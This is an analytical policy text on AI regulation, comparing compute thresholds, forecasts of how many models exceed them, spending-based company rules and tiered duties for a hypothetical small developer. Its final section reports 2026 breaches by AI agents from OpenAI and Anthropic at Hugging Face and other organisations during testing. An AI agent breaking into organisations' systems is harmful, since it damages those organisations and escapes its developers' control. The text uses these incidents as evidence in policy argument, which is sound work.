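A compute threshold still has practical advantages. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider could check how much compute a developer used without revealing the developer's secrets. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but a regulator cannot run them before a model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep compute as the first filter and add other measures later, such as capability tests and user numbers.

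Caputo (2025) agrees that compute rules put the burden on large companies, which can best bear it, but warns that these rules depend on progress coming from ever larger initial training runs. A more basic problem, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), is that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure, so outsiders have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's to judge whether a developer is exempt.

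A lower threshold would miss fewer capable models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^24 operations as the most cautious choice, because it was below the frontier, but one that may create unnecessary burdens. That threshold would cover Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and a great many models that pose little danger.

Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. One reason to lower it is that more efficient training makes smaller runs more dangerous. Reasons to raise it include cheaper computing, which brings poorer companies above the threshold, and evidence that the models above it pose little risk. In August 2026, Ferguson said that building a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper and that this was good for competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman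 Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. The same trend makes it less safe to assume that only rich companies can build dangerous models.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated the share that would go to training released models and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

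| Models counted | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, released that year | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, while the third counts a single year's releases. Judging by the medians, about 34 models would pass 10^26 in 2028 alone. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover about 15 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

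Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true figure fell within their intervals. This is a weak test, because they built the method using data from those same years. Their database also includes only notable models, so the medians may be too low. But the counts are worldwide, and no one country's law would cover every model. Kumar and Manning also counted models rather than companies. If each developer had released five of the 165 models, the EU threshold would cover 33 developers.

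A growing number of models could overwhelm a regulator with few technical staff. Raising a fixed threshold or letting it follow the frontier would keep the workload manageable, but Kumar and Manning recognise that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute training compute or from its position relative to the frontier. If an ability to help build biological weapons appears at 10^26 operations, it will still be dangerous when the largest models use 10^28. A moving threshold makes more sense for cyberattacks, if defenders have better models than attackers and have had time to use them.

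### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal to cover companies based on their spending avoids some awkward questions about which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses a model above a compute threshold to invent a more efficient training method, then uses that method to train a powerful model below the threshold. Under a compute-based rule, legislators would have to decide whether the second model counts, and different states might decide differently. A spending rule would cover the developer either way.

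Such a rule could also cover what a developer does before it finishes a model, such as how it protects secret training methods or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the largest AI companies may need "macroprudential" oversight, a term financial regulators use for protecting the whole financial system, not just individual banks.

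These reasons for watching large companies do not show that small ones are harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only kind, and their proposal also allows rules about models and uses.

Suppose that in 2028 a company with $30 million in revenue spends $200 million a year on AI. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a time when the largest existing model took 5 × 10^27. The designs would treat this company very differently:

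| Design | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 | Full duties |
| Threshold of 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Lighter duties |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest | No duties, because the line is at 5 × 10^26 |
| Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI | No duties |
| Compute filter at 10^25, followed by capability tests | Testing first, and heavier duties only if the model has dangerous abilities |

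The moving threshold also helps small companies because the largest training run on record can only grow, so a model that starts below the threshold will stay below it. The spending rule is predictable too, because a company controls its own budget. But both rules would exempt a small company even if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Newsom described a similar danger when he vetoed SB 1047.

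Only the last design bases the weight of the duties on how dangerous the model is. It costs the small company more at the start, and it needs a regulator with enough staff to run or check the tests. A government could reduce the burden by paying for the first round of tests, which would go further than the EU's simplified compliance for small companies.

### The break-ins as evidence

The best-documented breaches by AI agents in 2026, at Hugging Face and three other organisations, involved systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers. Both companies had joined the White House and Seoul commitments, had agreements with CAISI and had signed the EU's code of practice, but this did not prevent the harm. These breaches are not evidence for existing binding rules either, since SB 53 was already in force.

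The incidents do support close attention to large developers. A company that runs hundreds of capable agents at once can have an accident that a small laboratory could not, because the laboratory could not afford to run that many. The breaches also happened during testing, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that regulators should look at a company's activities as well as its finished models.

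The response to the Hugging Face attack also shows a possible drawback of restricting other developers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thought this was overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

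The lack of known breaches by smaller developers is much weaker evidence. These developers probably run fewer agents, but they also attract less scrutiny from journalists, governments and outside testers. If each breach had only a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, smaller developers could have caused five that summer and there would still be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none.

Government programmes may also have gaps. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary cyber framework so far does not cover open-source models. California could strengthen its reporting duty for smaller frontier developers by adding a modest penalty for failing to report. Reporting would cost them far less than an audit and would help regulators learn whether smaller developers really have fewer accidents.
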